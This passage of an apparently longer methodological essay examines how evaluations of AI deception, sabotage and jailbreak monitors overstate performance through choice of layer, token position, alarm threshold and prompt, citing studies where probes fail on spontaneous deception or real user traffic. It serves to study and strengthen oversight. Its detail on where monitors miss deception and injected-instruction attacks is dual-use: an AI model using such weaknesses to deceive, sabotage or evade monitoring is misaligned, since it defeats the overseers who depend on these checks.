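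Acharya and colleagues also found a small effect. They had up to 800 examples per task and compared 12 layers spread evenly through each model. They split the examples into three parts, chose the layer for each part by its average accuracy on the other two, and compared the result with the highest accuracy over all layers. The difference, averaged over the models, was between 0.001 and 0.019 depending on the task, and was no larger in deeper models. Before collecting the data, they committed to restating their earlier results if the average difference exceeded 0.03 and grew with depth. The true difference could be slightly larger than they measured, because they chose the layer for each part using accuracies from probes trained partly on that part. They acknowledge this but did not run the fully nested version.

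Sample size explains part of the contrast with the brain recordings. If the two classes are equally common, a useless probe's AUROC has a standard error of 0.046 with 159 independent examples and 0.009 with 4,135. Picking the best of many layers inflates the AUROC less when this error is smaller. For the spelling probes, an accuracy of 80% on 800 examples would have a standard error of 0.014, so even the largest average difference, 0.019, is not much more than one standard error.

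The layers of the language models also differed less in performance. When Lee and colleagues probed a Qwen model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, the five layers with the highest cross-validation scores were 17 to 21. Each scored above 0.93 and the best reached 0.943, so choosing any of the five would have made little difference. In the brain-recording study, one model had an AUROC of 0.708 at an early stage and about 0.51 at its output. A bad choice can reduce performance far more when the layers differ by that much.

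Lee and colleagues also tested simple rules for picking a layer, and their results can be used to estimate the total inflation from luck and knowledge together. Across all their models and datasets, the best layer had a mean AUROC of 0.952, and the layer halfway through the model had 0.941. If a builder would otherwise always use the middle layer, reporting the best layer's score overstates the builder's performance by only 0.011. Even a randomly chosen layer scored 0.918, only 0.034 below the best.

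These results are reassuring for a builder with hundreds or thousands of labelled examples of the behaviour the monitor will face. A builder with only 38 examples of sabotage is in a position closer to that of the Alzheimer's dataset, especially if the examples come from a few scenarios, because the monitor will then tend to get related examples right or wrong together.

Nested cross-validation also doesn't measure the effect of a change in behaviour, because it takes every example from the same dataset. In a small pilot with 817 examples, Lee and colleagues took the direction in the activations that separated ready-made true answers from false ones, and applied it to answers the model had written itself. The best probe on the ready-made answers had an AUROC of 0.943. The direction scored 0.477 on the model's own answers, no better than chance. An inflation of 0.010 is small compared with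 that drop.

### When source data choose the wrong layer

A comparison in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that choosing the layer and token position without target data lowers a probe's performance. The researchers rebuilt published probes for truth, lies and deception, and tested them on a model playing characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A probe did well if it ranked true answers above false ones, whatever the character believed.

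The layer for each probe on Llama 3.3 70B, an 80-layer model, was chosen using only a held-out part of that probe's training data. The chosen layer was the earliest one with the highest AUROC. It was between 18 and 34 for most probes, but two of the probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used layers 4 and 5.

The probe at layer 4, which I'll call the instruction probe, was trained on factual statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest. This task is probably too easy to identify a good layer. The instruction gives away the label, so the first few layers may be enough to separate the examples perfectly, and if many layers tie, the rule picks the earliest. The probe at layer 5 was trained on even less. Its builders asked the model "Are you being deceptive?" and subtracted the activations for "No" from those for "Yes". A single pair of answers is very little evidence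 about which layer will work on real lies.

Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that such early layers would put these two probes at a disadvantage, so they chose the layers again by performance on a separate set of lies told in role-play. This gave layers 22 and 36. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had originally chosen their layers in the same way. Comparing the results for both choices shows what difference the extra data made.

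| Test (AUROC) | Instruction probe, layer 4 | Instruction probe, layer 22 | Yes/no probe, layer 5 | Yes/no probe, layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, each answer under its own prompt | 0.645 | 0.862 | 0.470 | 0.196 |
| Characters, both answers under the same prompt | 0.472 | 0.438 | 0.474 | 0.655 |
| False answer is more likely | 0.493 | 0.399 | 0.409 | 0.643 |
| Character believes the false answer | 0.551 | 0.747 | 0.292 | 0.000 |
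| False answer obeys the instruction | 0.520 | 0.170 | 0.505 | 0.956 |

In the top row, the model gives its true answers as an ordinary assistant and its false answers in character. Using the role-play data raised the instruction probe's score in this row by 0.217. Von Klinski and colleagues did not use the test answers to choose the layer, so luck in the test sample cannot explain a gain from that choice. But the role-play data resemble this test, since both contain a model saying false things in character. This resemblance gives the target-information advantage described in the previous section, which here is about 20 times as large as the biggest change Lee and colleagues found with nested cross-validation.

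In the top row, though, the prompt differs between true and false answers, so a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. The second row removes this shortcut by placing both answers after the same character prompt, and there the instruction probe did slightly worse at layer 22 than at layer 4. The bottom row uses questions such as "What is 7+6?" with an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The true answer breaks the instruction by using round brackets, while the false answer follows it. The probe scored 0.170 at layer 22, so it usually ranked the false answer as more honest.

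Averaged over all five tests, the instruction probe scored 0.536 at layer 4 and 0.523 at layer 22. Layer 22 carries a stronger signal, since its scores on individual tests are further from 0.5, but much of that signal seems to concern whether the model is doing what it was told. Choosing a layer with role-play data therefore improved the score on tests like role-play without producing a better lie detector. The yes/no probe scored close to chance on most tests at layer 5, but at layer 36 it ranked obedient falsehoods correctly almost every time and the ordinary character answers mostly backwards. A builder would need labelled examples to predict whether the probe would rank answers correctly or backwards.

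How much of the 0.217 counts as inflation depends on what the builder would have done without the role-play data. Few people would deploy a probe at layer 4 of 80, because earlier work has found that middle layers usually work best. A builder who followed that finding might well have chosen a layer near 22 and lost much less. But the finding comes from studies that had labelled lies, and it may not hold for a new kind of deception. The extra help did not bias the study's main comparison towards its own probe. The study chose that probe's layer on training data alone, and the probe still scored 0.980 and 0.976 on the two character tests.

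### When every layer looks perfect

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) gives another example of source data that cannot identify the right layer. Probes trained and tested on replies in which the model had been told to deceive were 100% accurate at all five layers the study lists, from layer 20 to 40. When probes trained on the prompts for instructed deception were tested on spontaneous deception, which no prompt had asked for, their accuracy varied greatly from layer to layer.

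| Probe accuracy | Layer 20 | Layer 25 | Layer 30 | Layer 35 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed replies, tested on instructed replies | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Instructed prompts, tested on spontaneous replies | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.638 | 0.873 | 0.851 |
| Spontaneous replies, tested on spontaneous replies | 0.918 | 0.914 | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.922 |
| Spontaneous prompts, tested on spontaneous prompts | 0.575 | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.541 | 0.556 |

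A builder who chose the earliest layer with a perfect score would pick layer 20, where the transferred probe does no better than chance. Someone with labelled examples of spontaneous deception could choose layer 35 and report 87%. The comparison is not exact, because the perfect scores come from probes trained on replies, while the transferred probes were trained on prompts. The results by layer also come from a single random seed. Still, they show that perfect scores on source data are a poor guide to choosing a layer, because they give no way to rank the layers that achieve them.

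For spontaneous deception, the token position mattered more than the layer. Reading the reply was at least 91% accurate at every layer, while reading the last token of the prompt was never more than 58% accurate. A plausible reason is that the model had not yet started its answer, so there was no lie to detect. An instruction to lie is already in the prompt, so a builder who tuned the token position on instructed lies could easily pick one that works only when the model is told to lie.

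Two probes in the study by von Klinski and colleagues also differ in the tokens they read. Both were trained on the same statements about cities and Spanish words. One read the last token of each bare statement, while the other read the end-of-reply marker after each statement was formatted as a chat reply. On the character answers under their own prompts, the chat version scored 0.899 and the bare-statement version scored 0.628. The difference cannot be attributed to the token position alone, because the chat format changed with it and the chosen layer moved from 18 to 20.

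### Wrong layer or wrong direction

A probe can fail on a new behaviour because it reads the wrong layer. It can also fail because the model represents the new behaviour along different directions in its activations, in which case moving the probe to another layer may not help. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tried to tell these explanations apart for the Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters. It took a probe trained on one kind of deception and tested it on another kind in three ways:

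1. The probe stayed at the layer that was best for the kind of deception on which it had trained.
2. The same weights went to the layer that was best for the new kind.
3. A fresh probe trained on the original kind at the layer that was best for the new kind.

The change from step 1 to step 2 measures the effect of moving to the other layer alone. The change from step 2 to step 3 measures the gain from learning new probe weights for that layer. Overall, the score fell by 0.048 on the smaller model and 0.028 on the larger one, and gaps of 0.336 and 0.425 remained. If the layer were the main problem, the score should have recovered. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* therefore concludes that the failure is "geometric rather than layer-mismatch-driven", meaning that the kinds of deception correspond to different directions in the model's activations.

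Step 2 alone is not a fair test of the other layer. Each layer can arrange its information differently, so weights fitted at one layer may be meaningless at another. Step 3 avoids this problem but still brought no net gain.

The test does not rule out that another layer would have worked. It moved the probe to the layer where a probe trained on the new kind of deception does best, but a probe trained on the original kind may transfer best at a different layer. In the experiments with spontaneous deception, a probe trained on the target was almost equally good at all five layers, while the transferred probe ranged from useless to 87% accurate. Both happened to peak at layer 35, but the target-trained probe's advantage at that layer was only 0.007. An oracle selection would score the transferred probe itself at every layer on labelled target examples, as von Klinski and colleagues did with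 role-play, and could find a layer that the three-step test missed.

The large loss on the Gemma models is therefore consistent with the large gain for the instruction probe. When the directions differ, using target labels only to choose a layer may add little, and the builder needs target examples in the training data. But choosing the layer with target labels can raise the score a lot if some layer does transfer and the source data give a poor ranking of the layers.

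### Combining layers

A builder can use several layers instead of picking one. Lee and colleagues propose LayerMix, which scores every layer by cross-validation on the training data, keeps the best five, trains a separate probe at each, and averages their predictions. Its mean AUROC was 0.954, compared with 0.952 for the single best layer chosen with hindsight. Using three or seven layers instead of five changed the result by at most 0.002.

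LayerMix still needs labelled examples to rank the layers. If those examples come from the source behaviour, it can fail in the same way as the rule that chose layer 4, because all five layers it averages may be unsuitable. Averaging every layer needs no ranking and scored 0.944, so not choosing layers lowered the score by about 0.01 on these datasets. All these figures come from training and testing within one dataset, so they do not show how well averaging works on an unfamiliar behaviour.

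Even when builders don't have to choose a layer, they still have other settings to tune, and some of them matter more. On instruction-tuned versions of the three models, Lee and colleagues compared two strengths of the penalty on large weights. A probe at the best layer scored 0.935 with the weaker penalty and 0.957 with the stronger one, while LayerMix with the stronger penalty scored 0.960. Strengthening the penalty therefore raised the score about seven times as much as combining layers did. In a sweep with one model, the same strength was best on all three datasets, so luck probably explains little of the difference. A builder who reported LayerMix as free of tuning would be omitting the penalty strength, the setting that mattered most.

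Hollinsworth and colleagues built four probe designs to detect sabotage, all of which read six layers spaced evenly between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. Two of the designs train a separate probe at each layer and average the ones whose training loss (error on the training examples) is below 0.6. Another joins the layers' activations and compresses them. The most flexible design, the axial probe, is a small transformer that learns which tokens and layers to combine.

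None of these designs requires the builder to find the best layer on the target, and the cutoff of 0.6 uses only training data. But a low training loss shows only that a layer fits the source examples, and the layer may not work on other data. The instruction probe at layer 4 would probably have passed the cutoff. The 30% limit would have excluded it, since 30% of 80 layers is layer 24. But it would also have excluded layers 18 to 22, which were chosen for half of the ten probes in the study by von Klinski and colleagues. The range of allowed layers is also a setting, even if nobody adjusts it for each test.

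Hollinsworth and colleagues also searched over training options for their probes and checked that the chosen values worked across models. Their choice of follow-up question used knowledge of the target more directly. The probes read the model's activations after a question about its behaviour, and this question differed between the two sets of agent tests. On SHADE-Arena, they asked whether the agent had done anything the user had not requested. On BashArena, whose episodes are longer, less specific questions caused false positives, so they asked about a hidden side task, which is what the agent in those tests had been told to pursue.

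## Choosing the alarm threshold

After fixing the layer, the tokens and the weights, a builder still has to set the alarm threshold. Three common choices are the threshold with the highest accuracy on the test set, the one that gives a stated false positive rate on the test set's harmless examples, and the one that gives that rate on separate harmless data. Only the third keeps the test set out of the choice, but the separate data may not resemble the traffic the monitor will screen.

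### The most accurate threshold

Suppose a builder tests a detector with random scores on *n* positives and *n* negatives. The builder ranks the examples from highest score to lowest, then goes down the list keeping a running count, adding 1 for each positive and subtracting 1 for each negative. At any point on the list, the count divided by *n* equals the TPR minus the FPR for a threshold placed there, so balanced accuracy is 1/2 + count/(2*n*). Choosing the most accurate threshold therefore means choosing the point where the count is highest.

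The count starts and ends at zero, and for a useless detector every order of ups and downs is equally likely. By a standard result about random walks, the reflection principle, the count reaches *k* or more with probability C(2*n*, *n*+*k*) / C(2*n*, *n*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Adding these probabilities for every *k* from 1 to *n* gives the expected highest count, and from it

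expected balanced accuracy = 1/2 + [4^*n* / C(2*n*, *n*) − 1] / (4*n*)

With 50 positives and 50 negatives, 4^50 / C(100, 50) is about 12.56, so the expected balanced accuracy is 0.5 + 11.56/200, or about 0.56. It is 0.62 with 10 of each and 0.52 with 500 of each. If the builder also waits for the results before deciding whether high or low scores indicate lying, the figure for 50 of each rises to about 0.58. All of the excess over 0.5 comes from making these choices after seeing the results.

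Medical screening has the same problem. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* describes drawing simulated studies from a large database, choosing the best cutoff for each one, and comparing its measured accuracy with that of a cutoff of 8 or higher in the whole database. Studies with 100 participants overstated sensitivity (the medical name for the TPR) by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The excess was 4.9 points with 200 participants, 2.2 with 500 and 1.8 with 1,000. The share of healthy people correctly cleared was never off by more than 0.6 points, probably because depressed people are a minority in such samples, which makes sensitivity the noisier figure.

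A comparison between methods can also be distorted if only one of them has a suitable threshold. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) reports an apparent gain of 0.089 in F1, a measure that combines the TPR with the share of alarms that are correct, on diabetes data in which positives were more common in the target population than in the source population. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, a model can score better on such data by flagging more people. The gain disappeared when the baseline's threshold was also chosen, using only source data.

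### A stated FPR on the test set

Researchers who report a TPR at a 1% FPR often choose the threshold that flags 1% of the harmless test examples, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did. This guarantees a 1% FPR on the test set, so the test cannot show whether the threshold would keep the FPR at 1% on new data. The reported TPR also tends to be too high for the stated FPR.

Suppose the monitor has scored *m* harmless examples. A new harmless example of the same kind is equally likely to land in any of the *m* + 1 gaps above, between and below their scores. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever a score exceeds the *r*-th highest of these scores, its expected FPR on new examples is *r*/(*m* + 1). With 100 harmless examples, an FPR of 1% on these examples allows one false alarm, so the builder can lower the threshold to the second-highest score. The expected FPR is then 2/101, or about 2%. With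 1,000 examples, it is 11/1,001, or 1.1%.

The difference between 1% and 2% can be large in practice. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave language models everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment applications, with pressures such as a conflicting order or a broken tool. An AI judge compared what each model told the user with what it had done. The researchers then trained a probe to detect false claims and tested it on 37 runs in which a Gemini model had made a false claim and 295 in which it had not. The probe read the activations of a different, open model as that model processed the transcripts.

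The probe's AUROC was 0.979. It caught all 37 positive runs at a 5% false positive rate (FPR), 56.8% of them (21 runs) at 2%, and 18.9% (7 runs) at 1%. A builder who fitted the threshold to 100 harmless test examples could report a detection rate as if it were measured at a 1% FPR when the true FPR was about 2%, where this probe catches three times as many runs. The exact percentages are uncertain with only 37 positives, but 14 of those runs scored between the 1% and 2% thresholds.

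### What an AUROC for each dataset hides

Researchers often prefer the AUROC because it needs no threshold. But if they compute it separately for each dataset, they compare harmful examples only with harmless ones from the same dataset, which in effect gives each dataset its own threshold.

Suppose one dataset contains short chats, with harmless scores around 0.2 and harmful ones around 0.4. Another contains long coding sessions, with harmless scores around 0.6 and harmful ones around 0.8. The AUROC is 1 on each dataset. If all four groups are the same size, pooling them lowers the AUROC to 0.75, because every harmful chat scores below every harmless coding session. A single threshold of 0.3 catches every harmful example but flags half of the harmless ones, while a threshold of 0.7 raises no false alarms but misses half of the harmful examples.

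In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) measured such shifts with a probe that flags violations of written rules in 20 regulatory domains. They fitted the probe and its threshold in one domain and tested both in another, for all 380 ordered pairs. The mean AUROC fell only from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains. A threshold set for a 5% FPR gave a median FPR of 7% in the new domain, but 26% to 31% at the 95th percentile of pairs. Most transfers were therefore tolerable, but a minority would have produced more false alarms than an operator could handle.

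Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to detect prompt attacks, leaving out one dataset at a time and testing on it. The threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 on two of the datasets to 0.73 on another. That range overstates the harm of using a single threshold, since 0.5 lowered F1 by less than one percentage point on the dataset where 0.73 was best. But on one of the datasets where 0.01 was best, 0.5 lowered F1 by 17 points. A single threshold of 0.01 raised the F1 on all the datasets together from 0.793 to 0.848, but finding that value required labels from the held-out datasets.

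Even a change of wording can shift the scores. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) covers probes that judge whether answers to medical questions are correct. For one small model, a probe trained on textbook wording had an AUROC of 0.733 on textbook wording and 0.753 on patients' wording. But the best threshold varied between styles, so a threshold tuned on textbook wording could not be reused as is.

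Labels from the target data can fix this. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) built a detector that flags unusual activations, using only safe examples. When the test included unfamiliar harmless text, its AUROCs on six language models were only 0.265 to 0.750. The detector already sorted activations into clusters, so the researchers used 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data to shift and rescale the scores within each cluster. This works much like setting a separate threshold for each cluster, and it raised the AUROCs to between 0.962 and 0.986.

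Chen and colleagues call this step calibration, but it also uses samples from the target data. They argue that an operator could realistically collect such a small sample. However, someone monitoring for a behaviour that nobody has yet observed would have no examples to collect, and would have to use the detector uncalibrated.

### An error in a published threshold

Setting the threshold on separate harmless data prevents the builder from choosing one that happens to work well on the test set, but the builder must still calculate it correctly. Cooney and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, replicated the deception probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which had a published true positive rate of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. They could reproduce that performance only by following the released code where it appeared to differ from the described method.

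The probe scores a reply by averaging its token scores, so the threshold for a 1% FPR should be the 99th percentile of these averages across harmless calibration replies. According to the replication, the released code instead took the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled from all the calibration replies. After Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the TPR on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

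The threshold was chosen on calibration samples, not test data. The mistake was counting tokens when the claim was about replies, which would not have been visible in the AUROC.

Since the TPR fell after the correction, the original threshold must have been too low and flagged more than 1% of the calibration replies. This is slightly surprising because single-token scores vary more than averages do, which would tend to make the 99th percentile of the token scores too high. Differences in reply length could explain it. Suppose 95 calibration replies have 1,000 tokens each, all scoring about 0.1, and five have 10 tokens each, all scoring about 0.6. The short replies contribute only 50 of the 95,050 tokens, so the 99th percentile of the token scores is about 0.1. A threshold at that level flags all five short replies, so the FPR is at least 5%.

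Cooney and colleagues add that the original study warned that thresholds were unstable and that small changes, such as using a different layer, caused large changes in the TPR. Losing 23 percentage points because of one step in the procedure is consistent with that warning.

### Curated prompts and real users

Harmless calibration data are often tidy instructions written for a dataset, while real users send fragments, insults, role-play and pasted text. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested whether thresholds set on such instructions carry over to real prompts. They compared five jailbreak detectors on four language models. Four of the detectors use the model's internals, and the fifth measures how unusual the text is. They set each threshold for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of written instructions, and then measured the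 false positive rate on ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real user prompts.

On WildChat, the false positive rate (FPR) exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. MTK, a detector that compares each prompt with a bank of harmless and harmful examples, had an FPR between 11.6% and 27.2% on ToxicChat. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could produce an FPR of up to about 9%, but most combinations were above that. Setting MTK's threshold on an equally small sample of ToxicChat gave fewer false alarms than setting it on Dolly, so the kind of calibration prompt mattered as well as the number.

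Part of the problem was that MTK and the linear probe had used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text. Dolly prompts therefore received especially low scores, which made the threshold based on them low too. A builder who sets the threshold on data from the same collection as the harmless training examples can expect the same result.

When Tehabsim and colleagues instead set the thresholds on real user prompts, the FPR returned to roughly 5%, but the detectors caught fewer attacks. The results for the linear probe, averaged over 12 types of jailbreak, were as follows.

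| Linear probe, threshold set for a 5% FPR | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | 95.4% | 88.0% | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold | 70.5% | 68.3% | 50.6% | 40.3% |

An evaluation that set the threshold on Dolly prompts and measured the false positive rate (FPR) only on more Dolly prompts would have reported 95.4% detection at a 5% FPR for Llama 2. On real users' prompts, that threshold gives a 19.8% FPR, and lowering the FPR to about 5% reduces detection to 70.5%. At a 1% FPR, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although the mean AUROC was as high as 0.962.

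Averages over attack types also hide near-total failures. One type of attack appends an optimised string of characters to the request. On Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for this type but caught only 0.2% of the attacks at the 5% threshold. On Llama 2, it caught 11.4% of them at an actual FPR of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. The Llama 2 attacks had nearly identical scores, just below the threshold, so a slightly different calibration sample could have raised the detection rate from 11.4% to 100%.

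An operator who has real traffic can use a sample of it to set the threshold, but must know that the sample is harmless. If the sample contains attacks that score highly, the threshold will be set too high and the monitor will miss more attacks.

### One budget, many chances to raise an alarm

An FPR also needs a unit. If a monitor checks an agent ten times during a task and has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check, the operator will have to review far more than 5% of harmless tasks. With independent checks, the share is

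1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 = 40.1%

If a monitor has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on each check and the checks are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 64.2% of harmless tasks with 20 checks. But checks within one task are usually related, so the rate per task can't be calculated from the rate per check alone. With ten checks per task, it can be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

*AgentDecept* measures TPR on whole runs, which average 16 turns, but sets its thresholds for a 1%, 2% or 5% FPR on single neutral turns. If turns were independent, a 1% FPR per turn would cause false alarms in about 15% of harmless runs. The true share was probably much lower, judging by the AUROC of 0.979. At that AUROC, only 2.1% of pairs of one deceptive and one harmless run are ranked in the wrong order. At the 1% threshold, 30 of the 37 deceptive runs scored too low to trigger an alarm, so any harmless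 run above the threshold would outrank all 30. At most 2.6% of harmless runs could therefore have been above the threshold (0.021 × 37/30), provided the AUROC compares the same runs.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, deals with the problem by taking the highest score across attempts at each task and setting the threshold on those maxima. The main experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads text containing an attacker's hidden instructions. Gao ran a Qwen agent ten times on each case and recorded its activations just after it read the planted text. The monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal. Gao set the thresholds on 100 separate cases before running the test once.

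A probe that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts. But no test score reached the threshold locked for a 5% FPR, so the probe raised no false alarms and caught none of the 38 cases in which at least one attempt was unsafe. If the cases are independent, zero detections rules out a true detection rate above about 9% with 95% confidence. The AUROC and the detection count are not directly comparable, because the AUROC is measured over attempts and the count over cases.

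Gao's primary probe, which read only the last token of the request, caught two of the 38 cases at the 5% threshold. At the 10% threshold it caught 20, but it also raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 cases with a safe attempt, or 18.7%. A monitor that combined the activations with the visible text had a false alarm rate of 20.0%. Each case had ten chances to trigger an alarm, but this cannot explain why the rates exceeded 10%, because Gao had set the thresholds using the highest score in each case. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of the primary probe raising 14 or more false alarms would have been only 0.0017. The two sets of cases came from different user tasks, and the scores for safe attempts evidently shifted between them.

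Gao classes the AgentDojo test as having insufficient support because it had 38 unsafe cases and the plan required at least 40. The monitor caught none of the 38, so two more cases would hardly have changed the result. The number of attempts per case matters more. Ten attempts represent a system that may retry a task, and the detection rates changed sharply when Gao recalculated them for fewer attempts. The results therefore do not measure how the monitor would perform on an agent that tries once.

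### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

Gao set thresholds with a guarantee, using a known result about ranked samples. The aim is to be 95% confident that the true FPR is no more than the budget α. The most cautious finite threshold is the highest score among *m* independent harmless units. Its true FPR exceeds α only if all *m* scores fall in the lower 1 − α of the distribution, which has probability (1 − α)^*m*. To keep this probability at or below δ, the builder needs

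*m* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For a 5% budget and 95% confidence, α and δ are both 0.05 and the formula gives 58.4, so the builder needs at least 59 independent harmless units. A 10% budget requires 29 and a 1% budget requires 299. With more data, the builder can set the threshold below the highest score and keep the guarantee. With 100 units, the threshold can be the second-highest score for a 5% budget and the fifth-highest for a 10% budget.

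The units must be independent, so ten attempts at one task count as one unit. In another test, on browser tasks, Gao had 23 independent task templates for calibration, too few even for a 10% budget. The procedure therefore set no threshold, although the probe's AUROC was 0.874. A monitor without a threshold raises no false alarms, but Gao warns against counting that as a success.

The guarantee assumes that harmless cases in deployment come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. AgentDojo comfortably met the minimum but still had nearly twice the permitted false alarms at the 10% budget. The formula also doesn't account for the TPR, which falls when the threshold is set more cautiously. With 69 calibration units, being confident of staying within a 5% budget requires setting the threshold at the highest score. The expected FPR is then 1/70, or 1.4%, so most of the budget goes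 unused.

### Two settings where activations helped

Gao also tested monitors on high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues and on requests that a small Llama model might refuse. In both settings, detection at the strict thresholds improved when a monitor used activations as well as the visible text.

| Setting and monitor | AUROC | TPR at 5% threshold | Actual FPR | TPR at 10% threshold | Actual FPR |
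|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, text only | 0.940 | 37.7% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 5.0% |
| High stakes, text and activations | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusal, text only | 0.899 | 61.3% | 4.7% | 74.1% | 11.8% |
| Refusal, text and activations | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |

On the high-stakes data, the AUROCs differed by only 0.017, but the TPRs at the 5% threshold differed by 26 percentage points. The AUROC therefore understated the value of the activations, whereas it overstated the value of the AgentDojo probe. The gain of about 8 points at the 10% threshold could be chance. The high-stakes thresholds were based on only 69 harmless conversations, and the actual FPRs in the table show how conservative they were.

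In the refusal setting, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data. When Gao left out these requests, the combined monitor still caught 70.7% at the 5% threshold, compared with 62.3% for text alone. Neither setting reached the 80% true positive rate that Gao required at both thresholds, but Gao chose that requirement for the project, and an operator with a second monitor might accept a lower rate.

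Gao then trained a refusal probe to do well at FPRs below 10% instead of over the whole range. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold its TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its actual FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Someone choosing between the probes by AUROC would have rejected this one, even though it did better at the 10% threshold. But Gao tried this after seeing the test results, and a version aimed at the 5% threshold lowered the TPR there from 71.9% to 57.4%.

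## Choosing the prompt

A prompt can be any text, so it offers far more options than a threshold, which is a single number, or a layer, which is one of a few dozen. Builders write prompts at three points. A language-model monitor needs instructions that define the behaviour and the form of the answer. A probe like the one Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained needs a pair of instructions, one to be honest and one to be deceptive. Some builders also ask the monitored model a follow-up question before they read its activations.

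Rewording a judge's instructions can change its verdicts considerably. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts with the same definition of harm and had one Claude model use each to judge six models' replies to 400 risky requests. For one of the six, the share of replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt. Even prompts that differed only in phrasing gave results up to 20.1 percentage points apart. Most of the variation came from copyright requests, where the harm is debatable. The share judged harmful in that category varied by 39.6 points, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment shows how much someone could shift the result by choosing among prompts, but not which prompt is right.

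The wording of follow-up questions matters less. Cooney and colleagues trained probes with three wordings, which asked whether the model had lied, had been honest or had given a truthful answer. The median balanced accuracies were 0.82, 0.79 and 0.79. One of the alternatives beat the original on 12 of 30 models, so reporting the best wording for each model would have raised the average by 0.015. They compared the wordings on their evaluation set, but they published all the scores, so readers can see how little the choice mattered. Including a follow-up question at all may matter more than its wording. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a follow-up exchange raised a probe's AUROC for Llama on two of three datasets but lowered it for Qwen.

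### Attempts that nobody can count

When a builder reports the best result from an 80-layer model, readers know that the builder had at most 80 layers to choose from, and they can estimate how much luck contributed to the score. They can't make the same estimate for prompts. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the possible prompts, unlike thresholds, have no natural order and no fixed number. A builder can rewrite a prompt 50 times in the same file and publish only the last version.

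A bigger danger than luck is probably that a prompt, unlike a layer number, can describe the behaviour the monitor is tested on. A builder who reads the transcripts that a monitor got wrong and adds a warning about each one has written knowledge of that behaviour into the monitor. Luck probably matters less because the upper bound on selection optimism grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 3.0 standard errors for 80 to 5.3 for a million.

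### The few-shot result

The problem first attracted attention in work on few-shot learning, in which a language model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) noticed that researchers often used many more labelled examples to choose the prompt. They asked how well the models would do if researchers had to choose the prompt using only those few examples.

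Their main test covered 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born, with about 12 candidate wordings for each. The builder had five labelled examples with which to choose a wording. Perez and colleagues tried two selection rules on nine models, the largest of which was GPT-3. Both rules pick the wording with the lowest score:

cross-validation score = −(1/5) Σ ln *p*(answer *i* | question *i* and the other four examples)

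description length = −(1/5) Σ ln *p*(answer *i* | question *i* and the examples before it)

Cross-validation leaves out each example in turn and measures how much probability the model gives to that example's correct answer after seeing the other four. The description-length rule puts the examples in order and measures how well the model predicts each answer from the earlier examples, so the model makes its first prediction without any examples. The name comes from data compression, because storing the answers takes fewer bits when the predictions are good. Perez and colleagues averaged both scores over all 120 orders of the five examples.

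On held-out labels, the chosen prompts were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best prompts. They closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For most of the models, a prompt chosen by cross-validation had about a 56% chance of beating a randomly chosen one. With the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing.

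Some of the 5 to 7 point gap may be luck. Perez and colleagues estimated each prompt's accuracy on 120 examples, which gives a standard error of up to 4.6 points, and they seem to have used the same examples to identify the best prompt. But different wordings probably get many of the same facts right, which would limit the effect of luck. The poor choices are not surprising, since five examples are weak evidence of which of 12 wordings is best. A monitor builder may have thousands of labelled examples, but of a different behaviour from the one the monitor is meant to catch.

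### Instructions that train a probe

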